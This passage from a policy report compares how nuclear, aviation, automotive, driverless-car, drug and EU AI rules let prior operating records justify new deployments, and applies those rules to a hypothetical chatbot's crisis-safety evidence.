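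- Engineers have an adequate way to detect any failure.
- There are more than 100 tests.
- No test fails.

A nuclear shutdown system meets most of these conditions. It normally resets after each shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next. Failures are easy to detect because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. At the Sizewell B power station in England, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 emergencies. About 4,600 clean tests would have been enough for 99% confidence.

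The assumption that the mixes match is the difficult one, even for a reactor, because nobody knows exactly which emergencies the reactor will face. The scale factor is a way around that assumption.

### Aircraft software

Aircraft makers usually justify their software by how they developed it. The main standard is DO-178C, which the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, accepts as a means of compliance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. A company can instead use *product service history*, a record of earlier operation, to meet some of the standard's objectives.

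Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, a guide for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain how this worked under the previous version, DO-178B. The history had to be an unbroken period of operation in a known environment, during which somebody recorded successive failures. Whether a regulator accepted it depended on six things:

- how well the company kept track of software versions
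- how effective its problem reporting was
- how stable and mature the software was
- how relevant the old environment was to the new one
- the actual error rate
- the effect of any modifications

Ferrell and Ferrell count people, procedures and operating modes as part of the environment, as well as computer hardware. For a chatbot, the equivalent would include the moderators and standing instructions as well as the model.

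The handbook gives no minimum length for a history. An industry committee had tried to set one for each level of risk but couldn't agree, because the proposals came from software reliability theory, which some people didn't consider mature. For the most critical functions, a long enough history would be hard to get anyway. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of systems on large aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and by the rule of three, showing that would take 3 billion hours without such a failure.

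Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) turned the conditions into decision diagrams for the FAA in *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems*. An assessor compares the old and new installations, operating modes, connections to other equipment, and the range and rate of incoming data. If the new environment is harsher, the company may need extra endurance tests. Mutuel and colleagues concede that most paths through the diagrams end with the assessor discarding the history, and that companies seldom use the process largely because it is difficult.

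Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise this all-or-nothing practice. They find similar "no worse than before" principles in European transport rules and US rules for medical products, but none that specifies how much weight that belief should carry alongside new evidence.

### Car components and driverless cars

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, has a *proven in use* rule that lets a manufacturer rely on field data for a component if the component and its conditions of use are identical or very nearly identical to those in the record. The rule also requires a minimum amount of use. At the strictest of the standard's four risk levels, this is about 1.2 billion hours without an observable incident, which is a failure that the manufacturer learns of and that could have made the car dangerous.

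The requirement of 1.2 billion hours comes from the same formula as the rule of three, with 70% confidence instead of 95% and a limit of one incident per billion hours. A component with an incident rate exactly at the limit would therefore have a 30% chance of passing. If each car drives 400 hours a year, three million cars would reach that total in a year. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, at an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, come to about 14 million hours, or just over 1% of the requirement.

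The rule would be a poor model for chatbots. Salako and Muhammad explain that ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough at the task. A chatbot that misjudges a suicidal user usually has the second problem, as does a car that misreads a construction zone.

A record can be incomplete even if it includes every failure. For example, a log may record that a car's safety monitor made a mistake, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad find that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

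UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous products, requires the company to build a safety case and keep checking the case's assumptions against what happens in use. It sets no minimum mileage. An old record can be part of the case, but the company has to argue that the record applies to the new conditions.

### California's permits for new areas

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets specific mileages. It finalised its current rules on 28 April 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The rules are in the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

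A company that wants its first permit to offer driverless cars to the public must drive 50,000 test miles throughout the places and conditions where the cars will operate. Once it has a permit, it must drive another 25,000 test miles, submit an updated safety case and wait for approval before it can add a new area or type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph or change the hours of operation.

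The 25,000 miles of new driving are too few to show that the crash rate is low. A car that had injury crashes as often as San Francisco's human drivers, at 6.71 per million miles, would have an 85% chance of completing them without one. The new driving can reveal obvious local problems, but most of the assurance that the car is safe has to come from the safety case.

For heavy trucks, the California DMV explicitly counts test miles driven outside the state. A company that wants to extend a truck permit needs 250,000 test miles, of which up to 200,000 can be from elsewhere. For those miles to count, the company must have driven them in the same or comparable conditions and must give California all the reports the state requires, including those on crashes, system failures and hard braking. The rules include no explanation of why four-fifths of the miles can come from outside the state.

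The list of changes that need an amended permit includes a change in operating hours but not new software. Under that list, a software release like the one that preceded the school-bus violations in Austin would not need a new approval.

The DMV can also withdraw permission for part of a service. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* mentions limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. In August 2026, the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services separately, gave Waymo the last approval it needed to expand across the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The DMV had approved the same areas a year earlier, before its current rules.

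By November, California's DMV had ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after its cars had trouble with construction zones (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways*, 2026). The order treated freeway driving as a separate use, so Waymo's record on city streets couldn't make up for its failures on freeways.

### Medicines and bridging studies

Drug regulators often have to decide whether trials in one population apply to another. ICH E5, a guideline that regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on in 1998, lets a company submit foreign trial data instead of repeating every trial. The regulator considers whether the drug is likely to act differently in its own population because of genes, body size, diet, medical practice or other medicines people take. Problems are less likely with a drug that has a wide gap between its effective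 and harmful doses, and more likely with one that the body breaks down with a single enzyme that varies between populations.

If the regulator doubts that foreign results apply in the new region, it may ask for a *bridging study*, a smaller study done there to check whether they do. This study may measure how the body responds to different doses, or it may be a controlled trial with patients.

According to the guideline, about 300 patients are generally needed to assess serious reactions that affect around 1% of people. This agrees with the rule of three, since 3/300 is 1%. A separate safety study may also be necessary if the foreign data include a serious reaction, or if doctors abroad may report reactions differently. This reporting concern is the same as the one about detection rates for chatbots.

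The epilepsy drug carbamazepine shows how much a rare risk can differ between populations. It can cause Stevens-Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis, related and sometimes fatal reactions in which the skin blisters and peels. The US label gives an estimated risk of 1 to 6 per 10,000 new users in countries with mainly white populations, and about ten times that in some Asian countries.

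In 2004, Wen-Hung Chung and colleagues in Taiwan reported that all 44 of their patients with carbamazepine-induced Stevens-Johnson syndrome carried the gene variant HLA-B\*15:02. Only 3 of 101 patients who tolerated the drug carried it. A Taiwanese trial led by Pei Chen and published in 2011 found the variant in 7.7% of about 4,900 people. The historical risk of the reactions in Taiwan was about 0.23%. If nearly all of those cases were in carriers, a carrier's risk was about 3%.

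A European safety record would have contained almost no evidence about this group, because the variant is largely absent in people without Asian ancestry. If one European in 10,000 carried it, a study of 3,000 Europeans would have a 74% chance of including no carriers. The chatbot equivalent is a request class that is missing from the old record.

A bridging study might also have missed the problem. At a risk of 0.23%, there was about a 50% chance that none of the 300 Taiwanese patients in such a study would have had a severe reaction. To detect the problem, regulators would have needed either a much larger study or some knowledge of the cause.

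Once doctors knew the cause, they could test for it. In the 2011 trial, researchers advised carriers not to take carbamazepine and gave it to more than 4,000 people without the variant. None developed the severe reactions; at the historical rate, about ten would have. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of these reactions of about 7 per 10,000 for people without the variant, compared with the historical rate of 23 per 10,000 for everyone.

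"Asian" would have been too broad a risk group, because more than 15% of people carry the variant in parts of South-East Asia but fewer than 1% do in Japan and Korea. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake by treating "Hindi speakers" as a risk group when the risk depends on something more specific, such as local slang for suicide.

### The EU's code for advanced AI models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet some of their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. The people who led its drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

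Under the code, a provider can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have passed a full risk assessment that the provider has reported to the EU's AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

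The new model qualifies, for a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect such a rise.

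The provider then doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

None of these conditions requires any amount of incident-free use. A model released before the code can serve as a reference without a measured failure rate, though known incidents would count against it. The comparison is also between two models, so it can't show that one model is equally safe with two groups of users.

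Comparing capabilities makes sense for risks such as biological weapons, where a weaker model can usually give less help. It would make less sense for the example chatbot, because a cheaper model could score lower on every capability test and still handle a crisis conversation in Bengali worse. The condition about known differences might not exclude such a model if the provider had never tested it in Bengali.

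The code requires every provider to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation. The example chatbot's failures are also not among these. Public mental health is only on a longer list that providers draw on when looking for other risks.

### When the users or uses change

Before a launch, the provider must describe the foreseeable conditions in which its argument for acceptable risk would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, or if the model's use changes materially, the provider must update its report and repeat the risk assessment, though it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. Near misses and serious incidents can also trigger an update. A launch to children or in a new country could qualify as a material change of use, but the code has no test for this and requires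 no minimum sample of new users.

The deadline is looser when the users change than when the model does. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. For other updates, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns that an update is needed. A company that opens an unchanged model to a new group could therefore argue that it may launch first and update the report afterwards.

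The code is more specific about reporting. After learning that its model was involved, a provider has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health. It must also look for incidents in news reports, social media and incident databases, and make it easier for users and other companies to report them. These duties should make records more complete, but failures that nobody notices will still go unreported.

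### What company frameworks count

The largest AI companies also publish safety frameworks for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. These mostly tie new assessments to a model's capabilities. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, a model needed a full new assessment if it was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also required new work if a significant change in how the company deployed a model meant that earlier reports no longer reasonably applied. Its examples of such changes were new features, customer fine-tuning and the release of the model's weights, and did not include new groups of users.

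Deployment history was supporting evidence. For models that needed stronger safeguards, Anthropic's policy required the company to decide in advance what evidence, such as an analysis of past use, would show that the risk was still acceptable, and to review that evidence regularly. Neither policy set an amount of incident-free use that could replace a test. Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 details may no longer be in force.

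Companies use old conversations more than these policies require. OpenAI replays them to forecast failure rates. Its caution about applying results from its own staff to outside customers is close to what an aviation regulator would expect. But the company chooses to do this, and no outside body has to approve the comparison.

### How the conditions compare

| Field | Similarity of use | Reporting | Changes to the product | New data |
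|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial software | Same mix of demands | Every failure detected | Nuclear practice: retest from scratch after a fix | More than 100 clean tests, often thousands |
| Aircraft software | Relevant environment, including people and procedures | Effective problem reporting | Versions tracked and effects of changes assessed | Depends on the gaps |
| Car components | Nearly identical | Incidents known to the maker | Nearly identical component | None if the record is long enough |
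| Driverless cars in California | New areas, roads and hours need approval | Crashes and other events in the first application | New vehicle models need approval, but new software isn't listed | 25,000 test miles for an amended permit |
| Medicines | Genes, diet and medical practice compared | Foreign reporting may be questioned | Dose may change | Bridging study if there is doubt |
| Advanced AI models in the EU | Material changes of use require an update | Serious incidents, with deadlines | New model compared with a reference model | New assessment, but no minimum sample of users |

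The fields differ most on whether they require new data. ISO 26262 does not require it because the old record is enormous and the new use is nearly identical. California and the drug regulators accept less similarity and ask for local evidence to compensate. A chatbot developer's situation is closer to the cases these regulators handle, because a new country or age group is never nearly identical to the old one.

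### What a chatbot provider could do today

Version control is the easiest condition to meet. A provider can record which model, instructions and filters produced each reply, and count only conversations with the combination it plans to launch. This shortens the record. If the example chatbot's million conversations were split equally among ten successive versions, only 100,000 would count, and the upper bound in the source population would rise from 3 to 30 per million.

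The provider can also compare the two usage profiles, but they won't match as IEC 61508 requires. It would have to use the scale factor and, where the same people return, count users instead of conversations. Complete reporting is much harder, because a provider can estimate its detection rate but can't meet the requirement to detect every failure.

The equivalent of a bridging study is feasible now. Suppose a regulator applied California's truck rule to the example chatbot and required 30,000 clean conversations, with at least 6,000 from the target population. Those 6,000 would include 300 with people in crisis. If crisis conversations are equally difficult in both populations, these 300 and the 1,000 in the old record would together give an upper bound of about 115 failures per million, just above the developer's limit of 100. Another 200 clean crisis conversations would lower the bound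 to that limit, so a rule that specified the number of crisis conversations would work better than one that specified only the total.

The provider could also write down before the launch what would invalidate its argument, a requirement borrowed from the EU code. For the example chatbot, the list might include a crisis share above 5%, a language in which nobody had tested the monitor, and the removal of a filter.
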